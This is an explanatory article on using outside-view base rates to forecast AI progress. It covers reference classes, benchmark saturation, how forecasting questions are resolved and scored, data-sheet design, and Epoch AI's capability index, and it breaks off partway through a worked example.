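# Outside-view data for forecasting AI progress

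## Inside view, outside view and base rates

Forecasts of AI progress give a date or a probability for something AI systems have not yet done, such as reaching a given score on a test or doing a given kind of work. One way to make such a forecast is to start from how fast AI systems reached earlier scores and achievements. Psychologists who study judgment developed this method, which they call taking the outside view, before forecasters applied it to AI. Forecasters compile dated past results into spreadsheets called data sheets, from which they compute rates and trends. An early set of these sheets came out in 2019 with a database of 76 AI forecasting questions.

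### The curriculum team

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision-making for high schools in Israel. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a meeting about a year into the work, at which Kahneman asked everyone to write down how many more months a complete draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, to recall other teams that had tried to build a curriculum from nothing and say how much longer they had needed from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% of them had given up. Of the others, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average in resources and potential.

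The team dropped the subject and carried on, and finished the textbook about eight years later. Collins's *The outside view*, which follows Kahneman's later retelling, reports that nobody ever used it. Collins also points out that the expert's first estimate had been much like everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams but had not applied it to his own.

The estimates of 18 to 30 months came from the inside view, which means forecasting a case from its own details and an account of how it will unfold. The expert's second answer came from the outside view, which means forecasting from what happened in similar past cases, before looking at the details of this one. The distinction is older than these names. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US defence research agency that became a journal paper in 1979, described an "internal" and an "external"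 approach and the two kinds of information behind them: case data about the particular novel, patient or project, and base-rate data about how such novels, patients or projects have generally turned out.

They attribute the inside view's optimism partly to arithmetic. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs, the weather holds, and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time dismisses each of them. But if there are ten independent mishaps, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%. A planner taking the outside view instead looks at how long similar buildings usually take.

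The curriculum story is a single case told by one of its participants, and the expert's figures came from memory. Kahneman and Tversky had somewhat broader evidence, including a study of engineers who underestimated how long power-station repairs would take. They cautioned that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their proposed correction procedure.

### Reference classes, base rates and anchors

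A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. For Kahneman's team, it was the earlier curriculum teams. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in that class. In this case, 40% of the teams gave up, and those that finished took seven to ten years.

Choosing the class involves a trade-off, which Kahneman and Tversky illustrate with a publisher who wants to predict a new book's sales. The class of all hardcover novels is large and has reliable statistics, but the books in it vary widely. Books by the same author resemble the new one most closely, but there may be only a handful, and the new book could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Books on the same topic may be the best compromise.

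The publisher will have an opinion of the manuscript too, and the procedure combines it with the base rate. Suppose that books in the class sell 4,000 copies on average and that the publisher's intuitive estimate for this one is 12,000. How far to trust the intuition depends on how well such intuitions have predicted sales. If the publisher could say which of two manuscripts will sell better in 80% of pairs, a rough index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 (it would be 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfect ordering). The corrected estimate keeps that fraction of the distance from the average:

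4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The 4,000 is an anchor here, meaning a number from past data that the forecaster starts from and then adjusts. Psychologists also use the word for a bias, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number whether or not it is informative. A forecaster who starts from a poor anchor will therefore usually correct only part of the error.

### Benchmarks, record series and saturation

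For AI, most of the past data come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. GPQA Diamond, a well-known benchmark, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It includes only questions that expert validators answered correctly and that at most one in three non-experts got right.

Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists one evaluator's results for well over a hundred models on the same test. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 50.25% of the questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 91.67% in November 2025, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 95.45% in February 2026. A forecaster can extract a record series from such a list by keeping, in date order, only the scores that were higher than all earlier ones. The series includes both Gemini models but leaves out Claude Fable 5, a later model from Anthropic,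 because its 93.18% was below Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

Scores are easier to compare when a single evaluator ran all the tests, because prompts and settings affect the results. For this reason, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, checks the GPQA Diamond scores that developers report for their own models against its own runs.

Vals AI no longer tests new models on GPQA Diamond, because the benchmark is saturated: top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this idea into a number. They take the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which is the size of difference that chance alone would readily produce on a test of that length:

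R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ].

Here m is the square root of the number of questions, used instead of the number itself to be cautious. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. On Vals AI's list the best score is 95.45% and the fifth-best is 93.94%. With m = √198 ≈ 14.1, R is about 0.18 and the index is 0.97, which Akhtar and colleagues label very high (0.9 and above). With m = 198 the index would be only 0.64, which they label moderate. The index depends a good deal on the choice of m, although Akhtar and colleagues found that this choice hardly changes the ranking of benchmarks.

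In a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of 0.7 or more. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age was not statistically significant on its own.

Akhtar and colleagues use *stagnation* only for a benchmark on which the top models are tied but still short of the ceiling. The distinction matters to forecasters because scores on a stagnant benchmark may rise again when a new kind of model arrives, while scores on a saturated one have no room to rise. Their index cannot distinguish the two by itself because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models tied at 30% would look as saturated as five tied at 95%.

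### Frequencies and trends

Forecasters use past data in two ways that rest on different assumptions. The first is to count how often something has happened. If the record score on a benchmark rose in six of the last eight quarters, a forecaster would estimate a 75% chance that it will rise in the next one. This assumes that the past rate will continue. The expert's 40% was also a frequency, and applying it to Kahneman's team meant assuming that curriculum teams were still giving up about as often as before.

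Extending a trend assumes that the past rate of change will continue. On Vals AI's list, scores rose by 41.4 percentage points in the 18 months between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, or 2.3 points a month. A forecaster who extended that line in November 2025 would have expected 98.6% by February 2026, but the actual record was 95.45%. By the end of March, the same line passes 100%, the maximum score. A good forecast therefore depends on the shape of the trend as well as its slope, and a straight line is the wrong shape near the top of a benchmark.

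A frequency avoids that error but doesn't show how high the next record will be. The average of past scores doesn't either, since a new record is by definition above every earlier score. Kahneman and Tversky concede that their procedure, which pulls estimates toward the average of the class, will almost never predict an outcome beyond all previous ones. Forecasters of AI records have to predict such outcomes, so they build their reference classes from changes (gains per year, or months between two scores) more often than from the scores themselves.

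### How a question is stated and scored

A forecasting question fixes in advance what will count, so that people can't simply claim afterwards to have foreseen rapid progress. The *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, includes the question "What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?" FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The question specifies a quantity and a deadline, and a resolution rule specifies which source will settle it. Other questions are yes-or-no, and forecasters answer them with a probability.

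Settling a question under that rule, which is called resolution, can be untidy. The website AI Digest included the same FrontierMath question in a survey, and Epoch AI reviewed how well the 421 participants did. Another question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models pose through persuasion. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, and the question was never resolved. For OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, the organisers revised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its review.

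Forecasters also anchor on the starting figures printed beside a question. When the survey opened, it gave 55% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. OpenAI then announced its o3 model, which raised the record to 71.7%, and the organisers updated the figure several weeks after the survey opened. Some participants still started from 55% in their written reasoning.

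For a numerical question, a forecaster gives a range of values with probabilities attached. Suppose someone had put a 10% chance on a FrontierMath record below 25%, a 50% chance on one below 40%, and a 90% chance on one below 60%. The record at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, just above that forecaster's 50th percentile. (The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was also 40%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that this is the median of the participants' own medians.) One question is too few to judge a forecaster, but over many questions the results should land evenly across the percentiles, with about one in ten below the 10th and one in ten above the 90th. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, it typically falls outside in more than a quarter of cases.

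Percentiles show whether a forecaster's uncertainty was the right size, but someone who always gives the same very wide range can pass that test. The log score also rewards precision. For a yes-or-no question it is ln(p), the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and all others are negative. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, they score −0.01 and −0.001, a negligible difference. If it does not, they score −4.6 and −6.9. The bolder forecast scores better on average only when the true chance of being wrong is below about 4 in 1,000. The score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. For numerical questions, Metaculus takes the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster placed at the result.

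### Why AI is a hard case

The outside view works best when there are many similar past cases. Kahneman and Tversky single out weather forecasters, whose ranges for the next day's temperature contained the true value about as often as they should. These forecasters see the same patterns repeatedly and learn the outcome each time. Transport planners also have a workable set of similar past cases with known outcomes. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the first use of reference class forecasting on a project, a tram line in Edinburgh, and compares cost data on transport projects spanning 70 years.

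No comparably long data series exists for AI. On Vals AI's list, models went from answering half of GPQA Diamond correctly to saturating it in under two years, and a benchmark that lasts two years yields only a few records. Adding benchmarks helps less than their number suggests, because the same models are tested on all of them. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. Twenty benchmarks may therefore provide far fewer than twenty independent cases.

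The rate of change is unstable. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened, and o3 alone raised it to 24%. A base rate from the months before o3 would have reflected a different pace of progress, and forecasters could not be sure whether the jump began a new trend or was a one-time gain.

The milestones that people most want forecasts of, such as AI systems that carry out AI research without human help, have never happened before. Kahneman and Tversky called such problems "essentially unique", giving as examples the date of a cure for leukaemia and the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. They wrote that an expert facing such a problem has only the details of the case to go on. As a partial solution, they suggested changing the quantity being predicted. The costs of developing two unlike products are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they overran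 their budgets may be easier to compare. Similarly, a forecaster can ignore what a benchmark tests and ask how many months the record score on a benchmark usually takes to rise from one level to another. This works for a new benchmark because there are earlier ones to compare it with. To forecast the automation of research this way, someone first has to argue that a past series resembles it, and forecasters disagree about how close the resemblance must be for the result to count as an "outside view".

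## Compiling a data sheet and matching it to a question

Before forecasters can argue about whether a past series resembles a future milestone, someone has to compile the series and word a question about the milestone. In 2019, Jacob Lagerros (posting as Terraform) and Ben Goldhaber published material for both tasks in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*. They offered a dictionary of AI terms, a council of researchers to settle questions that needed expert judgement, and a database of 76 questions with detailed resolution conditions and several data sheets.

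### The 2019 database

The questions came from the pair's work on Metaculus AI, an offshoot of Metaculus where forecasters' comments had helped them make the wording more precise. They took other questions from existing collections such as Stanford's AI Index, and often had to rewrite the resolution conditions. In a column headed "Robustness", they rated how well each question avoided a list of common faults.

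In 2019, forecasters met online to work on the questions about compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a system. One was whether, by 2024, there would have been a two-year interval in which the compute used in the largest training run did not double. Others used eightfold and 32-fold growth instead of doubling. The forecasters had a spreadsheet of past training runs and counted five overlapping two-year periods between 2012 and 2018. The largest run's compute at least doubled in four of these periods, grew tenfold in three, and grew 32-fold in one or two (they found it hard to tell).

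One participant then asked whether they were counting the right thing. The question covered about five years, and a single slow interval in that time would be enough for a yes. If one two-year period in five is slow, the chance that a five-year stretch contains one is higher than 20%. The data since 2012 covered too little time to include more than one separate five-year stretch. Most participants still put the chance of an interval without a doubling between 10% and 30%.

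They also relied on an estimate that AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system that DeepMind announced in January 2019, had used several times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which had set the record in October 2017. According to later estimates, AlphaGo Zero held the record for almost four years, until August 2021, which would mean the slow interval had already begun when the forecasters met.

### Where a question and a series come apart

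Suppose E is the event people care about and Y is the outcome written into the question. Lagerros and Goldhaber adopted a criterion from Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, that P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) should both be close to 1. A data sheet holds past values of Y, so it is useful to the extent that those values predict the next one and Y still corresponds to E.

*Best practices for question writing*, a guide from the same project, lists the ways this can fail. In a spurious resolution, Y happens without E. The guide's example is a question about whether an incident in the South China Sea, which several countries claim, will cost a human life. A battleship accidentally running over a fishing boat would be enough for a yes. Similarly, if the US government nationalised Ford for reasons to do with car manufacturing, it would also nationalise an "AI lab", because Ford has a self-driving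 research division. Records of accidents at sea might be quite good for forecasting the South China Sea question, but they would be little help in estimating the risk of war.

A trivial pathway is a cause that is unrelated to the task's difficulty but largely determines the answer. One question was when a program would play Angry Birds at a superhuman level with no hardcoded knowledge. The game involves launching birds at structures, and it is hard for AI because it requires reasoning about physics. Researchers hold a yearly contest, and TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* notes that humans were still undefeated in 2017. But few people were working on the problem, and in some years the programs got worse. The date therefore depended mostly on whether anyone with enough money and skill would take up the problem. The scores in a spreadsheet of contest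 results would have depended as much on who entered as on what was possible, so a few years without improvement would have been weak evidence that the game was hard.

Another question was how little practice the best system for Dota 2, a team video game, would need by 2020. Forecasters could answer it by guessing whether OpenAI would build another Dota system, without considering how fast learning methods were improving. The compute questions have the same weakness, since their answers depend partly on how often anyone runs a very large experiment. The same problem arose in the AI Digest survey, where many participants expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, because such scores would invite scrutiny. They overestimated this reluctance, and the record ended up well above the median forecast.

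Badly chosen thresholds also waste a question. The date at which AI can do 100% of jobs may be much later than the date at which it can do 99.999% of them, because of a few unusual jobs (the guide's example is underwater basket weaving). A threshold of $100 trillion for global investment in AI research in 2020 would have been too high, because everyone could be sure investment would stay below it. A data sheet helps by showing the range in which the answer is uncertain. For investment, the guide suggests thresholds between about $30 billion and $100 billion.

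Lagerros and Goldhaber gave a "high" robustness rating to a question that seems open to several of these faults: whether a neural network would reach at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. They had rewritten its resolution condition so that any one of three things would count:

1. a credible report of a neural network scoring at least 70% on the tasks in a 2019 DeepMind paper;
2. a verdict from a council of experts that a sufficiently competent lab could, with 95% likelihood, build such a network if it tried;
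3. a result on some other benchmark that the council judged, with 95% confidence, to be equally impressive.

The council addresses the Angry Birds problem by judging what a lab could build. Similarly, *Atari early*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes a survey of AI researchers in which a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not any lab chooses to. The allowance for other benchmarks covers the case where researchers lose interest in DeepMind's tasks.

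These devices bring the question closer to what people want to know, but they make it harder to match to the data, which cover only tests that someone ran. A forecaster who extends a series of published scores on DeepMind's tasks is forecasting only when a credible report will appear, and the question may resolve earlier. The forecaster must also guess how a panel would vote.

Lagerros and Goldhaber acknowledged that the rewriting does not fix one problem, and they had no good general remedy for it. The record holder on a benchmark is likely to have a method that suits that benchmark unusually well, so the top score overstates progress in the wider field. The problem gets worse when models have trained on the test questions. Epoch AI warns that many models have trained on mathematical material that may overlap with MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems.

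SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark from the AI Digest survey, had this problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated and recommends another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The record score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a forecaster could not tell from those scores whether the models or the test limited the gains. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions.

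Multiplying the two percentages gives a flawed share of about 16% for the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem properly might score only 84%. Yet when Epoch AI pooled its own runs of many models, 87% of the problems had been passed by at least one model. Some models must have passed faulty tests, either by luck or because they had seen the original solutions. Epoch AI had also cited analyses that put the flawed share at only 5 to 10%, so the benchmark's ceiling is uncertain.

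### What each row should record

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compiled an early collection of AI results in 2017, called *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*. In it, a "problem" has one or more "metrics", usually tied to a test data set, and a "measurement" is a particular team's score on a metric at a particular time. These measurements fit in a sheet with four columns: date, system, test and score.

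Those four columns aren't enough. In the table below, each model appears twice with the same date and test.

| Date | Model | Test | Score | Conditions | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | GPQA Diamond | 65% | Developer's own settings | Anthropic |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | GPQA Diamond | 55% ± 3 | Standard settings, mean of 16 runs | Epoch AI |
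| Jan 2025 | o3-mini (high) | FrontierMath | over 32% | Python tool, first attempt | OpenAI |
| Jan 2025 | o3-mini (high) | FrontierMath | 11% | Epoch AI's own agent software | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI attributes the ten-point gap on GPQA Diamond to differences in settings, but it can't say which ones because evaluators often don't publish their prompts. In the FrontierMath figures, which come from *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the same model scored three times as high in one set-up as in the other. A forecaster who used the 11% as a starting point and the next developer announcement as the following record would see a large jump even if nothing had improved.

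A data sheet needs columns for the tools a model could use, the number of attempts it had, and who ran the test. Some tests set strict limits. On WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. FrontierMath allows Python but limits each run of the code to 30 seconds (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

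The evaluator also matters because developers can choose to publish only the scores that make their models look good. Epoch AI counters this by running its own tests and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether good or bad.

A data sheet needs rules for dates and model names. The forecasters who worked on the compute questions had to decide whether an experiment's date was the end of training or the publication of results, and settled on the first public announcement. Scores can also be published long after a model is released, as when an evaluator runs old models on a new test. The model's release date is then the right one for measuring progress, but anyone reconstructing what a forecaster could have known at the time also needs the score's publication date.

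Anthropic released two different models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o, so a name alone may not identify a model. For its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, Epoch AI pools results only for models that share both a name and a release day. It uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings.

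A low score can come from bad formatting. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so random guessing gives about 25%, but Epoch AI measured 15% for a model called Yi-34B-Chat. Epoch AI's scoring gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, even if the answer is correct. A rise from 15% to 40% might therefore partly reflect models learning to follow instructions.

A test can change while keeping the same name. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI released a corrected version, having fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in all. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch AI's finding that scores went up while the ranking of models stayed much the same. The change therefore matters little for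 a question about which model is best, but it can distort an estimate of gains per year, because a series that switches versions in June 2026 would include a jump that came from the corrections.

Two more columns are needed to interpret the scores. The first is the human baseline. The survey of researchers that AI Impacts quotes includes the milestone of beating professional game testers on all Atari games. The DeepMind research behind that milestone compared its programs with one professional tester, who played on the same emulator under controlled conditions. A sheet should therefore record that "human level" on Atari meant that person's scores. RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Its scale includes the baseline, with 0 set at the performance of the starting code and 1 at a baseline set by human experts.

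The other is the maximum attainable score. RE-Bench scores can go above 1, and the survey page gave an estimated maximum for each task. These maximums range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82. Some participants forecast more than that, and Epoch AI suspects from their written reasoning that they had not considered the limit.

With a guessing rate and a maximum in the sheet, a forecaster can put benchmarks on a common footing. Before fitting the ECI, Epoch AI rescales scores so that guessing counts as 0 and the highest attainable score as 1:

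adjusted score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate).

Adjusted for the 25% expected from guessing, GPT-4o's 50.25% on GPQA Diamond becomes (50.25 − 25) / 75, or about 34%. For the old version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI puts the error rate in the three easier tiers at 43%, so the maximum score is 57%. The record of 40.7% at the end of 2025 is about 71% of that maximum, with about 16 points left to gain. This adjustment assumes that no model gets credit on a faulty problem, but the SWE-bench figures show that models sometimes do.

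### Turning rows into a record series

The same rows can produce several different series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares curves fitted to four measures of AI capability, prepares the data for each measure in four ways:

- *Record on release* keeps only models that scored strictly higher than every earlier release. Epoch AI and METR had used this method in previous work.
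- *Named releases* keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and leaves out minor variants.
- *Daily maximum* has a value for every day, equal to the best score available by then. It stays flat until a new record arrives.
- *Daily interpolated* also has a value for every day, but joins each record to the next with a straight line.

The choice matters most when developers change how often they release models. Suppose the best system that developers can build improves by a steady 12 points a year on some index. They release a model scoring 0 at the start of the first year and one scoring 12 at the start of the second. After that, they release a model every month, each scoring one point higher than the last.

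Only the releases have sped up, but the number of records rises from one in the first year to twelve in the second, so a curve fitted to those records will be much more sensitive to the second year. The daily maximum misleads more subtly. It averages 0 over the first year, because the only model available stays at 0 throughout, then 17.5 over the second and 29.5 over the third. A forecaster comparing yearly averages would see a gain of 17.5 points followed by one of 12, as if progress had surged and then slowed. The interpolated series averages 6, 18 and 30, a gain of 12 points each time.

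Release patterns have changed a good deal. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of July 2026, the second-longest lead was a little over three months, held by OpenAI's o1. A daily-maximum series includes GPT-4's score roughly 365 times, while a record-on-release series includes it once.

Most interpolated values are scores that no released model had on that day. A question about the best score on 31 December resolves on the daily maximum, which can be well below the interpolated line when releases are rare. Interpolation also needs a later record, so it can't provide values after the most recent one. For a question with a deadline, a forecaster might estimate the pace from the interpolated series and then account separately for the timing of the next release.

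Using named releases avoids some of the clutter from small variants, but someone has to decide which models count as the main ones, and the rule leaves out every other developer. Epoch AI found that its main conclusions held under all four methods. It also measured its curves' errors per day as well as per release, so that months with many releases would not dominate.

### Stale starting values

A well-made series can still mislead if its last row is out of date. The 55% that the AI Digest survey first gave for SWE-bench Verified came from Amazon's Q Developer Agent, before o3 reached 71.7%. A forecaster who expected a year of progress to halve the share of unsolved problems would predict 77.5% when starting from 55%, but about 86% when starting from 71.7%.

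The record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the stale figure would have given the slightly better forecast, but only by luck. The error in the starting point would have partly cancelled the forecaster's excessive optimism about the pace. Epoch AI thinks the old figure probably lowered the survey's forecasts somewhat, though the median was still too high.

The revenue errors were in the same direction. The survey put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (their current rate of income scaled up to a year) at $4.7 billion. OpenAI's part of that figure dated from August 2024, four months before the forecasting year began. Epoch AI now estimates that annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, or $6.4 billion together.

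The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the stated starting value. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $21.8 billion. The actual result was $30.4 billion, so by this estimate the stale starting value accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. Most of the rest arose because growth was about 4.8-fold, while many participants had assumed a doubling or tripling each year.

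With a date beside the figure, a forecaster could have made much of the correction without new data. August 2024 to December 2025 is 16 months, so someone who expected revenue to triple each year should have multiplied by 3^(16/12), or about 4.3, instead of 3. Treating the whole $4.7 billion as an August figure gives $20.3 billion, close to the $19.2 billion from tripling the true year-end value.

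The averaging period can also change a starting value. The survey included a question about the percentage of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem. The starting figure was 0.38% when averaged over September to December 2024, and 0.45% when averaged from March. The second figure is about 18% higher, and a forecaster who multiplies the starting value by an expected growth rate carries that difference into the forecast.

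### When the resolution shifts

The starting value can also depend on who measured it. The survey's FrontierMath question started from OpenAI's own score but resolved on one from Epoch AI, whose results are often somewhat lower. OpenAI reported about 24% for o3, while Epoch AI's best result for it was about 18.7%. The rise to 40.7% was therefore about 17 points from OpenAI's figure, but 22 points from Epoch AI's. A data sheet that mixes the two sources will understate the year's progress by about a quarter.

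Google's Gemini 3 Pro set the final RE-Bench score of 1.13 on five of the seven tasks, which changes the scale. The maximum is 1.82 for all seven tasks, but between 1.54 and 2.03 for five, depending on which five. Evaluators had also not tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and Epoch AI thinks either might have done better. The question therefore resolved to the best measured score, which may have been lower than the best score any available model could reach.

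OSWorld, the survey's computer-use benchmark, kept changing during the forecast period. A major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, and the maintainers later revised about 10% of the instructions. Another 10% of the tasks use live data from the web, so they may change within a few months even if nobody edits them. The organisers also revised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error of the median forecast of 60%, so how accurate the forecasters appeared depended on when someone looked up the score.

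The survey had four questions on whether OpenAI would raise a risk rating during 2025. Three resolved yes, and the fourth, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI withdrew that category. The base rate is three out of three if the compiler leaves out the persuasion question, and three out of four if the compiler counts it as a rating that did not rise. Neither choice is clearly right, since OpenAI might have raised the rating if it had kept the category. If the data sheet omits unresolved questions without saying so, readers can't tell that the compiler made this choice.

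Question writers can prevent some of this by naming the test version, the evaluator and a date after which revisions no longer count. Metaculus also advises them to choose sources they are sure will still be available when the question resolves.

### Data sets in late 2026

That advice mattered for anyone who relied on Papers with Code, a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked results by benchmark. The online course company Coursera gives its size as more than 18,000 papers, 1,500 leaderboards and 1,000 tasks. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025. *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), published by the would-be replacement CodeSOTA, reports that the old address now leads to a page of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The data survive in an archive that is no longer updated.

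Some forecasting questions had pointed to those leaderboards. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, directs readers to the one for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It includes a question about how much the best MMLU score will rise by the end of 2027, and anyone checking the result will need another source. The list marks some other questions as targets for data gathering because nobody had compiled the relevant numbers. One of these is about the year when AI will generate the designs behind at least 15% of new US patents.

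In May 2026 a Hugging Face employee relaunched Papers with Code at a new address. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reported about 3,000 evaluations on the site a week after launch. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and Niels was the only person verifying the results. He began with models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which runs downloadable models. Until the site covers more closed models, a "record" there may be a record only among open models.

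Epoch AI publishes the main current sources for forecasters. Its *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) offers benchmark scores as a spreadsheet download, and a column in the hub gives the source of each score. The hub also provides a software library with an example script that tracks the best model on a benchmark over time, so a forecaster can build a record series with little extra work. For questions about compute, the natural starting point is Epoch AI's database of more than 3,200 AI systems going back to 1950.

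| Data set | What it covers | State |
|---|---|---|
| AI Benchmarking Hub (Epoch AI) | Scores on more than 40 benchmarks, from its own tests and outside sources | Growing; Epoch AI began tracking nine more benchmarks in June 2026 and 13 in July |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | One combined score for each of 264 models, from 59 benchmarks | Recalculated as data arrive |
| AI Models (Epoch AI) | Training compute, size, cost and hardware of more than 3,200 systems since 1950 | Maintained |
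| Time horizons (METR) | Length of task that each model completes, in human working time | Version 1.1 in Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis |
| Papers with Code archive | Leaderboards up to July 2025 | Frozen |
| Revived Papers with Code | About 3,000 evaluations in May 2026 | Growing; one person checks results |
| EFF's AI progress collection | Results from many areas of AI research | No updates since 2017 |

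EFF's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* (2017) is useful mainly for older series. It carries a notice warning readers not to treat it as up to date.

A forecaster using the ECI should save a dated copy of the data. Epoch AI fits the index to all its scores at once, so adding a benchmark or model can slightly change an old model's index value even if nobody has retested it. The starting value for a question written against last year's index may therefore have changed by the time the question resolves.

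The index's sources are also uneven. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. Those 14 include many of the older tests, such as MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, so the early part of the index probably depends most on scores that companies chose to publish. Epoch AI excludes models from before 2023, because too few scores exist for them, and any model with fewer than four benchmark scores.

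## Joining short-lived benchmarks into one long series

A benchmark can distinguish between models only when their scores lie between its floor and its ceiling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's GPT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was far more capable. Near the ceiling, o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. Benchmarks saturate so quickly that no single one provides a long enough series to show whether progress has sped up.

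Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, joins many benchmarks of different difficulty into one long series. METR's time horizon uses one large set of tasks, which take people anywhere from seconds to more than a day, and expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time.

### From scores to a common scale

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the method behind the ECI. It resembles item response theory, the statistics that test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a single number for its capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is then

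score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, close to 100% when its capability is far higher, and close to 0% when it is far lower.

To convert a score p back to a capability, a forecaster inverts the curve, which gives α(C − D) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logit of the score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is about 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, since ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1, and a model that scores 88% is about 2 units above it, so the two models are about 3 units apart. The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 95% to 98% is almost as large a gain in capability as going from 27% to 50%.

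The slope determines how wide a range of capability the benchmark covers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. As a model's index value goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models better in that range, but models approach its maximum score sooner. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

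Benchmarks can be joined because some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose four models have these scores:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| W | 27% | not tested |
| X | 88% | 27% |
| Y | 95% | 50% |
| Z | not tested | 88% |

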